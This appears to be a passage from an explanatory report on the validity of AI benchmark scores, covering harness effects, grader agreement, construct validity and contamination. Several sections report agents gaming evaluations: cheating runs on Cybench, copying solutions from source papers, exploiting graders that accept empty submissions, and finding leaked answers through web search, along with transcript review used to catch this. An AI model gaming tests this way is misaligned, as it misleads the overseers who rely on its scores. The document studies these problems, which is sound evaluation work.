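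The standard error also leaves out *S*. If a harness prevents a model from using its tools properly, the model will do badly however many tasks there are. With 50,000 independent tasks and the same 80% score, the standard error would be 0.18 percentage points, but the harness would affect the score as much as before.

### How test settings change the score

Some score differences between settings are mostly noise. Epoch AI ran gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, on GPQA Diamond with several prompts and temperatures (temperature controls how random the model's word choices are). Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a gap that looks important on a leaderboard. Epoch found that these differences were not statistically significant, and scores from a single implementation varied about as much, so the experiment doesn't establish that the settings mattered.

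Harnesses matter more in tests of agents. According to Epoch, changing the harness alone moves GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. Both differences are several times the 1.8-point standard error. Repeated runs could confirm the score from each harness without showing which score better reflects the model's ability.

Brand and Denain describe one way such gaps arise. In Epoch's own tests, some models often could not call the tools the harness supplied, so the run failed. DeepSeek's R1-0528 scored 33% with Epoch's tools, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% with a different harness. If the claim is about repairing bugs, skill with one set of tools belongs to *S*.

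A harness can also change while the benchmark keeps its name. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page reports that scores rose significantly after a major upgrade to the harness, test environments and token limits in February 2026. Epoch re-evaluated key models, and its default graph now leaves out the older results. Someone comparing scores from before and after the upgrade could easily mistake the effect of the upgrade for an improvement in the model.

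Even the service that runs the model can distort a result. When Epoch ran gpt-oss on Amazon Bedrock through an intermediary, the reasoning effort setting was not passed on correctly, so the model performed the same at all three effort levels. A tester could reproduce this result many times and wrongly conclude that more reasoning doesn't help.

According to Epoch, a standard harness is usually enough for comparing models, but finding out how much the best systems can do requires the products that developers have built for them. Results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much scores can differ between the two kinds of harness.

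### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

The dispute over ARC-AGI-3 began before Astra's release. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness. That harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised long histories instead of cutting them off, the score rose to 38.3%. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but its explanation is plausible because a model that loses its plan after each move will struggle with a game whose rules it has to discover.

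In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra under both conditions on games that it does not publish in full. The headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, also differ in reasoning effort, so the results at equal effort make a better comparison:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
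| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Reasoning effort makes little difference to Astra's score with the Provider Adapter, the harness that produced the 99.9%. With that harness and no reasoning effort, Astra scores 34 points higher than it does with the standard harness at maximum effort.

ARC Prize publishes its testing code, but it calls these Astra's best observed scores and gives no results from repeated runs. Even if both scores reproduced exactly, they would support different claims. The 62.7% is evidence of how Astra performs with the same minimal interface as every other model, when it has to decide what to write in its notes, while the 99.9% is evidence of how it performs with memory features that its developer designed for it.

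The claim determines which influences count as irrelevant. If the claim compares models under identical conditions, the adapter's memory features would be an unfair advantage, so they belong to *S*. For a customer whose software uses those features, the standard harness adds an irrelevant handicap instead. ARC Prize now reports both scores with labels, so readers can choose the one that fits their claim.

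Neither score shows that Astra has general intelligence, and ARC Prize says it is not claiming this. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world, so even a perfect score with every harness would not show general intelligence.

### Coding agents that are consistently wrong

*Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026) shows how misleading consistency in a single measure can be. Mehta ran four models five times each on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, ten from each of five projects, using the same simple harness. The study compares how often a model submitted a patch with how often the patch passed the project's tests. The last column counts the tasks on which a model submitted a patch in all five runs and failed every time, which Mehta calls silent semantic failures.

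| Model | Runs with a patch | Runs that passed the tests | Tasks with five patches, all wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 97% | 65% | 7 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 4 of 50 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 19 of 50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 33 of 50 |

GPT-5 submitted a patch in all 250 runs, so its submission rate is very consistent, but the rate is a poor measure of whether it can repair bugs. Serious leaderboards report test results instead. Mehta argues that companies often have no trustworthy test for each bug an agent works on in practice, so they watch whether the agent finishes and returns something.

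Mehta emphasises that Gemini submits patches least often but solves more tasks than GPT-5. That reversal is uncertain because the 95% intervals for their pass rates overlap (42 to 56% for Gemini and 36 to 52% for GPT-5). The contrast between Claude and GPT-5 is stronger evidence, because they submit patches at nearly the same rate but Claude's interval for passing the tests (60 to 70%) lies entirely above GPT-5's.

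For most tasks, a model passed either all five times or never, so the repeated failures did not come from random slips. Wrong patches for the same task had an average textual overlap of only 0.18 to 0.39, depending on the model, so Mehta overstates the evidence by calling them "nearly identical". But patches for unrelated tasks overlapped at just 0.01, and a comparison of meaning also found wrong patches for the same task much more alike than unrelated ones. The agents seem to have repeated a similar idea in different code.

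In one task, Astropy, a toolkit for astronomers, was silently converting a certain kind of data, and the accepted fix removed the conversion. Claude chose each time to keep the conversion and add a warning, and GPT-5 made the same choice. Mehta treats this as a misreading of the task. But Brand and Denain give an example of an unclear task in SWE-bench Verified, where the issue proposes this kind of warning but the accepted fix didn't use one. If this is the same issue, the agents followed a reasonable reading and were marked wrong for it. Every model failed eight of Mehta's tasks on every run, and unclear descriptions or poor tests might explain some of these failures. Someone has to read the task to tell whether the agent or the test is consistently wrong, because more runs cannot show which.

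Mehta also asked the agents to first state their understanding of a bug, or to first write a failing test for it. GPT-5's pass rate went from 44.4% to 46.0% with the first request and to 44.0% with the second, so neither made much difference. In another experiment, on ten tasks, Mehta fixed the bug before the agent started. The right response was to change nothing, yet every model edited the correct code in most of its runs. These results come from one harness and only Python projects, so the rates may differ elsewhere.

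### When graders agree

Graders need a consistency check of their own. If two people, or a person and a model, judge the same answers differently, at least one verdict on each disputed answer is wrong or the standard is unclear. Raw agreement can be deceptive, however. Two graders who each pass 90% of answers at random will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Statisticians therefore correct for chance:

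*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If these graders actually agreed on 90% of answers, Cohen's kappa (*κ*) would be (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.44. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, examined 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 (47%) reported no statistic of this kind. Caban chose the papers to illustrate different problems, so the percentage is not an estimate for the whole field. Five of the papers had no ratings of their own to check.

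To test the survey's own method, Caban and three language models each classified all 55 papers, and Caban measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a similar statistic that works for any number of raters. Alpha was 0.834 for which agreement statistic a paper reported, if any, but only 0.37 to 0.54 for questions that required judgement, such as whether the statistic suited the study's design. Caban concludes that about 80% of the papers used a missing, incomplete or unsuitable statistic, but the four raters' individual figures ranged from 60.7% to 84.4%. The count of 26 is much better supported than the 80% estimate.

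This experiment also shows that a grader can agree with itself more than it agrees with others. The model Qwen gave the same answer across five runs 98% of the time when asked which statistic a paper used, but its agreement with Caban, measured by alpha, was 0.750. When the question was how a study had organised its raters, their alpha was 0.029, barely better than chance. Between 8 and 10% of the quotations that the models gave as evidence were not in the papers.

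Agreement with people is a more useful check on an automated grader, at least where people can judge the answers well. Caban reports that Gurram compared several graders with two human annotators, who agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.835. A text-matching program returns the same verdict every time, but its kappa with either human was only 0.049. A single language model reached 0.567 and a panel of three reached 0.432, so adding graders did not bring the verdicts closer to human judgement.

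Agreement among graders doesn't correct a flaw in the material they all see. In some benchmarks, a language model plays the customer an agent has to help. In a study that Caban cites, agents' success rates varied by up to nine points depending on which model played the customer, and the simulated customers were more polite and asked more questions than real ones. Graders might agree perfectly on whether an agent helped a simulated customer, but an evaluator would have to test the agent with real customers to learn whether it would help them.

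## How is a claimed capability tied to observable evidence?

A consistent score can have the wrong cause, so an evaluator has to justify the step from score to claim separately. Most of this work comes before the test:

1. State the claim, including the system and the conditions it covers.
2. Define the construct, including what it leaves out.
3. Work out what a capable system would do that an incapable one would not.
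4. Define the population of tasks that the claim covers, and draw a sample from it.
5. Choose a rule for scoring the answers.
6. List other explanations for a high score, and add tests that could expose them.
7. Name the result that would defeat the claim.

The last step has to come before anyone sees the scores, because someone who has seen them can say that the claim would be defeated by a result they already know did not occur.

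Suppose a company sells a homework helper and says that its model "can do school arithmetic".

### Defining arithmetic

The company's phrase could cover written sums, estimates, word problems, fractions, explaining a method or finding the mistake in someone else's work. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) calls such a broad collection of meanings the background concept. The evaluator narrows it to a systematised concept, an explicit definition that connects the term to things people can observe, before choosing tasks and scoring rules.

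The company might settle on the claim that the model, without a calculator and in one attempt, correctly answers at least 95% of English word problems that take one to four steps of addition, subtraction, multiplication or division with whole numbers up to 1,000. The claim leaves out fractions, estimates and explanations, so a good result would not show how well the model handles them.

Writing the definition down separately lets people without technical training argue about it. In an example from Wallach and colleagues, researchers count patterns such as comparisons with animals to measure how much of a system's output demeans social groups. Without reading any code, someone with a disability might object that the list of patterns omits calling disabled people "inspirational". A teacher could tell the company that a homework helper has to explain its method. The company could then test the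 model's explanations or stop implying that they are good.

The definition also determines which difficulties belong in the test. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) discusses GSM8K, a popular set of school word problems designed to measure reasoning. The paper suggests letting a model answer with an expression such as 37 × 48, which the scoring program would evaluate, so that a multiplication error does not count as a failure of reasoning. In the company's test, the same change would remove part of the arithmetic.

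According to Wallach and colleagues, designers of mathematics benchmarks usually do only some of this work. MATH's designers, for example, refer to "problem-solving abilities", while FrontierMath's designers refer to possible contributions to mathematical research. People describe both as tests of mathematical reasoning, but a model could improve on one without improving on the other.

### Choosing and scoring the problems

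A model that can do arithmetic should still answer correctly when the names and numbers in a problem change or when the problem includes an irrelevant detail. A model that has memorised published problems will often fail when the numbers change. Another model might add the numbers whenever it sees the word "altogether". It would correctly answer 12 to "Ana has 5 apples and Ben has 7. How many do they have altogether?" But it would answer 17 instead of 7 to "Ana and Ben have 12 apples altogether. Ana has 5. How many does Ben have?" The test therefore needs some problems where "altogether" calls for addition and some where it doesn't.

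To cover the whole claim, the evaluator can sort problems by number of steps (one to four), largest number (up to 20, 100 or 1,000) and whether they contain an irrelevant detail. This gives 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 types, and 25 new problems of each type make a test of 600. Copying problems from an existing exam would be quicker, but the exam may not cover the whole claim. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that bans calculators and therefore uses numbers that are easy to work with. Its questions would not test how well a model handles harder numbers.

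The evaluator also has to decide how much each type counts. Suppose the model correctly answers 99% of one-step problems, 97% of two-step, 93% of three-step and 85% of four-step problems. The plain average is 93.5%, below the company's 95%. But if half of the problems that pupils bring take one step, 30% take two, 15% take three and 5% take four, the expected accuracy is

0.50 × 99 + 0.30 × 97 + 0.15 × 93 + 0.05 × 85 = 96.8%

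With 150 independent problems of each length, the 95% interval for this figure is about 95.5% to 98.1%. The same answers therefore support the claim for one mixture of problems but not for the other, so the company has to say which mixture it means.

The scoring rule could compare the model's final number with the correct one. The scoring program would have to accept "1,000", "1000" and "1000 apples" as the same answer. A person should check a sample of its marks. A final number doesn't show whether the working was sound, so if pupils will see the working, the evaluator should mark that too.

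### Testing other explanations

Each rival explanation of a high score predicts a different pattern of mistakes:

| Other explanation | Extra test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The model memorised published problems | The same problems with new numbers | Accuracy drops |
| It reacts to keywords | Problems in which the keyword suggests the wrong operation | Wrong answers match the keyword |
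| It handles only common numbers well | Equally hard problems with rarer numbers | Accuracy drops |
| The harness gives it a calculator | The same problems with all tools turned off | Accuracy drops, mostly on large numbers |

Wallach and colleagues cite research that gives some support to the concern about common numbers. In that research, results on mathematics tests correlated with how often particular numbers appeared in the training data.

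A low score needs the same scrutiny. Bean and colleagues recommend testing any additional skills separately, so the evaluator could also give the model the calculations without the wording. If the model solves 12 − 5 but fails the problem about Ana and Ben, it probably has trouble with the wording. This failure still counts against the company's claim, which is about word problems, but it would not count against a claim about calculation alone.

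The company can now say what would defeat its claim. It might agree to withdraw the claim if the whole 95% interval on new problems lies below 95%, or if changing only the numbers in published problems lowers accuracy by more than three points. An interval that includes 95% would leave the matter undecided, as would happen with the plain average of 93.5%, whose interval runs from about 91.6% to 95.4%. The three-point limit is a judgement, and another evaluator could reasonably choose two or five. But some limit is necessary, because models have done significantly worse on new questions written to resemble GSM8K, probably because of contamination, Bean and colleagues think.

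### From the score to a decision

Once the test is designed, the evaluator can use Kane's approach from section 2 to check the whole argument. *Validation of educational assessments*, an introduction for people who train medical staff, describes the approach as four inferences: from a performance to a score, then to performance across the test setting, then to performance in real life, and finally to a decision. A claim about a theoretical construct needs one more inference, so *Validity arguments for patient-reported outcomes* lists five.

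| Inference | What it assumes about the homework helper | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The program marks right answers right and wrong answers wrong | A person's check of a sample of marks, including oddly formatted answers |
| Generalisation | The result on 600 problems holds for all problems of these types | A suitable sample, enough problems, an interval, and checks that the model did not train on them |
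| Extrapolation | The model does as well on what pupils actually type | Results on a sample of real homework questions |
| Theory | The model succeeds because it has arithmetic ability | A theory of that ability, and results on other tasks that match its predictions |
| Decision | A school should give the model to its pupils | The costs of mistakes, the effects on learning, and results for different groups of pupils |

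People easily confuse generalisation with extrapolation. *Reflections on a framework for validation five years on* (2015), from the exam organisation Cambridge Assessment, separates the tasks that a test might reasonably have included from the broader domain that people care about. Generalisation extends a result to the former, and extrapolation extends it to the latter. The 600 problems can represent all similar, neatly written problems, but pupils misspell words, leave out half the question or ask two things at once. Adding more neat problems would not show how the model handles such questions.

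Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together justify generalisation: the test data are independent of the model, the data points are drawn independently from one population, and there are enough of them. Weaker conditions are sometimes sufficient. Extrapolation relies mainly on further measurements, while the theoretical inference, which they call conceptualisation, relies more on argument about what the task involves. Kane treats extrapolation and conceptualisation as one step.

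Whether to act on a score also depends on what people want. Freiesleben and Zezulka ask whether the rule for acting on it reflects the benefits and drawbacks of doing so, treats subgroups fairly and avoids harming the wider system. A school might accept a system that answers 4% of questions wrongly if pupils usually notice the mistakes, but object if most of them affect pupils who are still learning English.

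Some researchers find this approach too flexible to be practical. *The interpretation-use argument* reports that criticism but defends the flexibility as useful for assessments that differ widely in type and complexity. Claims about AI systems also differ in these ways. But the flexibility lets an evaluator collect plenty of evidence for the easy inferences and little for the doubtful ones, so Freiesleben and Zezulka advise working on the weakest part of the argument first.

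### What survives when an inference fails

If the scoring inference fails, the company cannot rely on the 96.8% at all. This failure is often the easiest to repair, since the evaluator can correct the program and re-mark the saved answers. If generalisation fails because the model trained on the problems, the company can still say that it answered most of these 600 correctly. If only extrapolation fails, the claim about neatly written problems still holds, but the company cannot promise pupils the same accuracy.

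If the theoretical inference fails, the company can no longer say that the model succeeds because it understands arithmetic, and it has less reason to expect good results on fractions. But if the model has done well on a fair sample of real homework questions, the company can still predict that it will answer similar ones. Kane's comparison with a bridge is therefore slightly misleading, because not every claim depends on every inference.

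The decision can be wrong even when every earlier step in the argument is sound. For example, the model might answer 97% of pupils' questions correctly while the pupils stop practising. Similarly, *Preliminary validity evidence for a platform-specific assessment tool for robotic setup* concludes that the evidence for a checklist for setting up a surgical robot was good enough for giving trainees feedback, but not for deciding whom to accredit.

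Freiesleben and Zezulka's larger example is ImageNet, a benchmark on which models sort photographs into 1,000 classes. When researchers rebuilt its test set by the original method, models did 11 to 14% worse. Models also did much worse on later datasets, so an error rate on ImageNet is a poor guide to error rates on other photographs. But the ranking of the models hardly changed. In one study of 16 models, their order on ImageNet was almost the same as on other image classification tasks. ImageNet scores can therefore support the claim that one model classifies images better than another, but not the claim that a model misclassifies about 4% of images in general.

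About 20% of ImageNet's photographs could reasonably have more than one label, and when experts supplied all the suitable labels, the gaps between models shrank. A small difference in ImageNet scores is therefore a weak basis for ranking models or choosing between them.

### How often benchmark designers do this

The review by Bean and colleagues (section 1) is the broadest check of current practice. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading machine learning and language processing conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini removed the clearly unsuitable ones. Then 29 expert reviewers examined the remaining 522 papers and kept 445, each of which presented a new or substantially changed benchmark.

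In 78.2% of the papers, the designers defined what they wanted to measure. But the reviewers considered 47.8% of these definitions contested, such as that of "harmlessness", so only about 41% of all the papers had a widely accepted definition. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. For 12.3% of the benchmarks, the designers took all the tasks from whatever datasets were readily available, and for another 27.0%, they took some of the tasks from such datasets.

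Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, even counting those that merely suggested their design captured users' intentions better. Some papers compared their benchmark with others on a similar subject (35.2%), with human performance (32.4%) or with a more realistic setting (31.2%). Just 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of the other papers could not easily tell whether a gap between two models was due to chance.

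These percentages are approximate because some of the questions, such as whether a definition is contested, require judgement. Two reviewers independently examined 46 of the papers, and their average kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.524. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, including some of those developers cite most when they launch a model.

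The review by Bean and colleagues shows that many designers gave no reasons for thinking that their benchmarks measured the right thing. Some of those benchmarks may measure it anyway, so the review does not establish the claim they make on the project's web page that "most benchmarks don't measure what matters".

The paper itself makes eight recommendations to designers:

1. **Define the phenomenon.** State its scope, and measure its parts separately if it has several.
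2. **Measure only the phenomenon.** Check whether instructions, answer formats or other skills affect the scores.
3. **Build a representative dataset.** Sample deliberately from the possible tasks and check their quality.
4. **Acknowledge the limits of reused data.** Explain what has changed and compare results on the old and new versions.
5. **Prepare for contamination.** Test for it and keep some tasks private.
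6. **Compare models statistically.** Report the sample size and the uncertainty of each main score.
7. **Analyse errors.** Find out whether models fail because they lack the capability or for some other reason.
8. **Justify construct validity.** Explain how the definition led to the tasks, the scoring and the claims.

These eight recommendations cover most of the seven steps, but they don't include naming in advance a result that would defeat the capability claim, so a designer could follow all of them and still explain away any score.

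Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid for measuring performance on school mathematics questions. They are less satisfied when people use it to discuss logical reasoning, because its designers never explained how answering these questions relates to logical reasoning. The designers wrote new problems, had people check them and reported results over several runs, but they did not analyse the models' errors. Bean and colleagues would also have added private questions and reworded versions of the problems.

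### Coding benchmarks for current models

*Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools* (Berndt, Ralph and colleagues, 2026) covers some of what the larger review missed. It examines the nine coding benchmarks in the developers' reports on GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Only two, DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench, appear in all three reports.

The researchers looked for the construct that each benchmark's designers wanted to measure. They set aside FrontierSWE because its launch post gave too little information. Of the other eight benchmarks, only DeepSWE and SWE-bench Multilingual had an explicitly stated construct. One of the researchers inferred the construct for the remaining six from the task descriptions. For example, the researcher labeled SWE-bench Pro "software development capability" because its designers wrote that it reflects the complexity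 and diversity of real software development, though another reader might have chosen a narrower label.

The measurements are much narrower than most of these labels. Seven of the eight benchmarks report a pass rate, the share of solutions that meet the acceptance criteria, and five report nothing else. FrontierCode and SWE-Atlas also score qualities such as how easy the code is to maintain, using written criteria, some of which a language model judges. The eighth benchmark, Vibe Code Bench, instead reports how many of a web application's functions work when an automated user tries them. Berndt and colleagues caution that such scores leave out much of a software engineer's work, which is also true of SWE-bench (section 1).

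Adding more metrics would not be enough to fix this, because they can all measure the same small part of software engineering. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) advises reviewers to expect studies to explain how each metric relates to its construct, and warns that a benchmark's popularity does not make it valid or suitable for a particular study.

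Missing information about the tasks also makes other explanations harder to test. Berndt and colleagues checked what seven benchmarks publish about their tasks, after also excluding FrontierCode, whose data are not public. Six identify the repository behind each task, but only four state each task's programming language, and only two give any measure of difficulty. If a model passes 70% of the tasks, a reader often cannot tell from the published data whether it failed the hard ones, the ones in a particular language or some other group.

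Berndt and colleagues do not conclude that any of these benchmarks is invalid. They call the study preliminary, and they did not systematically check how the designers had validated their benchmarks, so they may have missed some evidence. A benchmark without a stated construct can also support a claim that stays close to its tasks. SWE-bench Pro, for example, could support the claim that a model can change a repository in response to a written issue so that the automated tests pass.

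## What besides the capability can raise or lower a score?

A model that answers arithmetic questions in one attempt, without tools, can reach the right number only by calculating, remembering or guessing it. An agent that can search the web, run programs and submit its work repeatedly has many more ways to succeed without the claimed capability. It can also fail at a task it is able to do, for instance because a tool breaks or it runs out of time.

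### Contamination

Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, describe contamination as information about the answer that reaches a system by a route other than the claimed capability. They distinguish five types, each with its own check:

| Type | What reaches the model | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The test item, even if reworded | Private items |
| Derivative | The documents behind the item | Items that combine several sources |
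| Temporal | The outcome that the item asks the model to predict | Questions that were still open when the training data ended |
| Distributional | Many items with the same pattern | Versions with new details that need the same ability |
| Acquired | The answer, during the test itself | Isolation from the answer and inspection of the run |

A private test set prevents only direct contamination. For example, if designers write a private medical benchmark from published case reports, a model's training data may still include those reports.

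Finding test material in the training data does not show how much it changed the score. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measured the effect with 2,048 small programming tasks. Each task has four options, only one of which works, and nothing in the task reveals which. Singh trained two copies of a model, each on the answers to a different half of the tasks. The copies scored about 25% on tasks whose answers they had not seen, the same as guessing. They scored 3.2 to 10.7 points higher on tasks whose answers they had seen, depending on the model and programming language.

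Rewording the tasks hardly changed this advantage, and 2.8 to 5.6 points of it remained when Singh changed the structure of the data or the programming interface. So contamination may still account for part of a model's score even if the model does equally well on reworded questions. The experiment used two open models and answers that they could only memorise, so the effect on commercial models could be larger or smaller.

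Contamination can also give a model practice on problems equivalent to the test items. For *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues searched training data from the open model Olmo 3 for problems worded differently from a test item but with essentially the same solution. In two programming benchmarks, they found at least one such duplicate for 76% of CodeForces problems and for every MBPP problem. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates.

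The researchers then trained Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the items in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves, including the half with no duplicates in the training set. When duplicates made up only 4 in every 10,000 training items, the rate the researchers estimated for real data, accuracy on the half without duplicates still rose by 10 to 11 points. Accuracy on a related benchmark, TrueDetective, stayed about the same. The model seems to have improved at MuSR's kind of puzzle without improving at reasoning in general. But Olmo 3 scored only 28% on TrueDetective, where guessing gives about 24%, so the benchmark may have been too hard to show an improvement.

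The usual check for contamination is to give the model new or altered tasks, as with the homework helper in section 4. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) cites drops of up to 8% on new questions resembling GSM8K. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports drops of 13.3 and 15.8 points after researchers changed the requirements or starting code of familiar programming tasks. These drops are evidence of contamination only if the new or altered tasks are no harder than the originals. An evaluator can test this by giving both versions to people, or to a model whose training ended before the originals appeared. If their scores fall by the same amount, difficulty explains the drop.

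*Test of Time* (2025) describes another common check, which compares a model's scores on questions released before and after its training data ends. Again, the newer questions may be harder.

Software that looks for signs of contamination in a model is less reliable. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) tested detectors on a model that researchers had deliberately contaminated. As the researchers trained the model further with reinforcement learning (trial and reward), one detector's average score for telling questions the model had seen from ones it hadn't fell from 57.5% to 52.9%, where 50% is chance.

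### Answers within reach during the test

An agent with web access can find a benchmark's answers even if they weren't in its training data. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used six medical benchmarks to study agents that search the web over many steps. On MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, their main agent came across the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions. It answered 97.5% of questions correctly when it had found the answer and had not earlier found the question without its answer. When its searches returned only links to sites that host benchmarks or exam questions, it answered 84.4% correctly.

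Wang and colleagues estimate that leaks inflate scores by up to 4%. Their comparison assumes that the groups of questions are equally hard, which is doubtful. When the agent found the text of a MedMCQA question but not its answer, it was right only 61.7% of the time. Finding the text is unlikely to make an agent less accurate, so these questions were probably harder.

Blocking access to leaked answers gives a clearer comparison, but the evaluator has to leave ordinary research available. Without web search, the same agent's accuracy on MedMCQA fell from 87.3% to 72.5%, but that drop includes the loss of ordinary medical research as well as leaked answers. NIST's *Background* describes a more selective test by the company Scale AI, which blocked only Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks. Performance fell by about 15%.

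Evaluators can also inspect records of what an agent did. CAISI, the AI testing centre at NIST, has too many to read by hand, so it uses language models to search them for known kinds of cheating (CAISI, *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*). Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* reports that at least 0.3% of runs on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, and at least 4.8% on an internal benchmark succeeded through cheating. The true shares could be higher because reviewers can miss cases.

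### Patterns, graders and repeated attempts

Programs that generate test tasks can leave a pattern that gives away the answer, such as always listing the correct item first. The evaluator can shuffle the order or change the generator and see whether the score falls. A faulty grader can give credit for work that does not meet the task's requirements. The evaluator can have a person check a sample of the grader's marks (section 4) and can also test the grader with empty and deliberately wrong submissions.

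An agent that sees a score after each submission can raise that score by adjusting its work until it matches a hidden target, without learning anything that would help with a new target. Limiting the feedback and computing the final score on unseen data would show whether the improvement carries over.

Selection raises scores even when every run is honest. If a system passes a task with probability *p* on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one pass in *k* attempts is

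1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*

With *p* = 0.3 and *k* = 5, this is 83%. That figure is useful to someone who can recognise the successful attempt, but it is much higher than the system's 30% chance of succeeding in one attempt.

Choosing the highest-scoring harness has a similar effect. Suppose ten harnesses are equally good, but chance makes their scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 1.8 points. The highest of the ten scores will be about 2.8 points above the harnesses' true level on average. A developer can avoid this error by choosing the harness on one set of tasks and reporting its score on another.

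### How often do shortcuts change the score?

Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, looked for five sources of shortcuts: public answers, withheld information that the agent could reach, patterns in generated tasks, feedback that reveals the target, and flaws in the grading process. They use "protocol" for everything between the task and the score, including the files an agent can read, its tools, the feedback and the grader. They call a protocol valid if success requires the claimed capability, the same requirement that Saxon and colleagues set (section 2).

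They separate three findings that an auditor could easily confuse. The protocol may offer a shortcut, the agent may use it, and the grader may give credit for the result. An agent that reads a hidden file but ignores it in its answer has not inflated its score. An empty submission that receives full marks has an inflated score even though the agent did nothing clever. Where a fair comparison exists, they measure the inflation as

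*G* = *S*(with the shortcut) − *S*(without it)

where *S* is a score from 0 to 1.

Shao and colleagues audited 2,385 runs on 15 benchmarks, using a language model to judge the evidence. The share of positive runs was highest on Frontier Science, a set of scientific research tasks (67.0%, or 331 of 494 runs), and AutoLab, a set of long research and engineering tasks (24 of 36). No other group of runs exceeded 21.7%, and five groups had no positive runs.

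These rates are not directly comparable. The Frontier Science rate covers only the 494 runs that passed, out of 960. About 34% of all 960 runs were positive. The 24 AutoLab positives are tasks that offered a shortcut, including some that the agent solved properly. For five benchmarks, the researchers had preselected suspicious runs, so those rates are poor estimates of how common shortcuts are.

The judge also made mistakes. On 53 Frontier Science runs that people had labelled, it caught 29 of the 38 in which the agent had copied from a source (a recall of 0.76) and wrongly flagged two of 12 genuine solutions. It matched all 21 human labels on another benchmark, but that sample is small.

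In the five cases with a comparison, *G* ranged from 0.447 to 1.00:

| Case | What raised the score | *G* | Basis of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildClawBench | Grader accepted an empty submission | 1.00 | Rescoring with a validity check |
| EdgeBench | Gap in the grader's safeguards | 0.859 | Scores from the benchmark's designers |
| EdgeBench | Feedback revealed the target | 0.835 | Scores from the benchmark's designers |
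| Causal discovery probe | Pattern in generated data | 0.621 | Data without the pattern |
| Frontier Science | Access to the source paper | 0.447 | Runs that did not use the source |

These cases show how severe the problem can be, but not how large the effect typically is. Shao and colleagues constructed the causal discovery probe themselves, and the two EdgeBench cases come from its designers' reports on building the benchmark. The Frontier Science comparison is between runs that closely matched the source paper (average 0.850) and the rest (0.403), and the two groups may also have differed in other ways.

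A shortcut's effect on a benchmark's average depends on both *G* and the share of runs that gain from the shortcut. If 5% of runs gain 0.9 each, the average rises by 4.5 points, but if only 0.3% do, it rises by less than 0.3 points.

### Is looking up an answer always a failure?

In Frontier Science, the agent found and copied the solution from a published paper in most positive runs. This defeats the claim that the agent can derive the result itself, but it is some evidence that the agent can find relevant research, which is part of a scientist's job.

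NIST judges validity by whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of the model's intent. The evaluator's intent is a good guide when the evaluator also makes the capability claim, but other people often use the same score to support a different claim. Angulo and colleagues' definition of contamination handles these cases better because it makes contamination depend on the capability claimed.

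A practical test is whether the system could get the answer the same way in the situations the claim covers. An engineer who needs a sorting network, a fixed series of comparisons that puts a list in order, may sensibly look up a published one. If an agent does the same, its score supports the claim that it can supply good networks, but not that it can invent them. A score earned by finding the benchmark's answer key supports neither claim, because new problems don't come with one.

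Taken literally, the necessity condition is too strict. Guessing passes a quarter of four-option questions, so no multiple-choice benchmark would satisfy it. A more workable condition is that a system without the capability should be unlikely to pass. By Bayes' rule, a pass multiplies the odds that the system has the capability by

*P*(pass | capable) / *P*(pass | not capable)

If a capable system passes a task 95% of the time and an incapable one 5% of the time, a pass multiplies the odds that a system is capable by 19. If a leaked answer lets the incapable system pass half the time, a pass multiplies those odds by only 1.9. An evaluator can estimate the chance of passing without the capability by testing systems that should lack it, though such systems will be hard to find for a broad capability.

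Necessity doesn't guarantee that a test covers the whole construct, either, as with the syllogism benchmark in section 2.

### Why a low score is weak evidence of incapacity

Success may require other things besides the capability being tested, so a system that fails may lack the capability or any of these other things. Cognitive scientists therefore distinguish competence, the underlying ability, from performance, the use someone makes of it on a particular occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the distinction to the linguist Noam Chomsky and applies it to AI systems.

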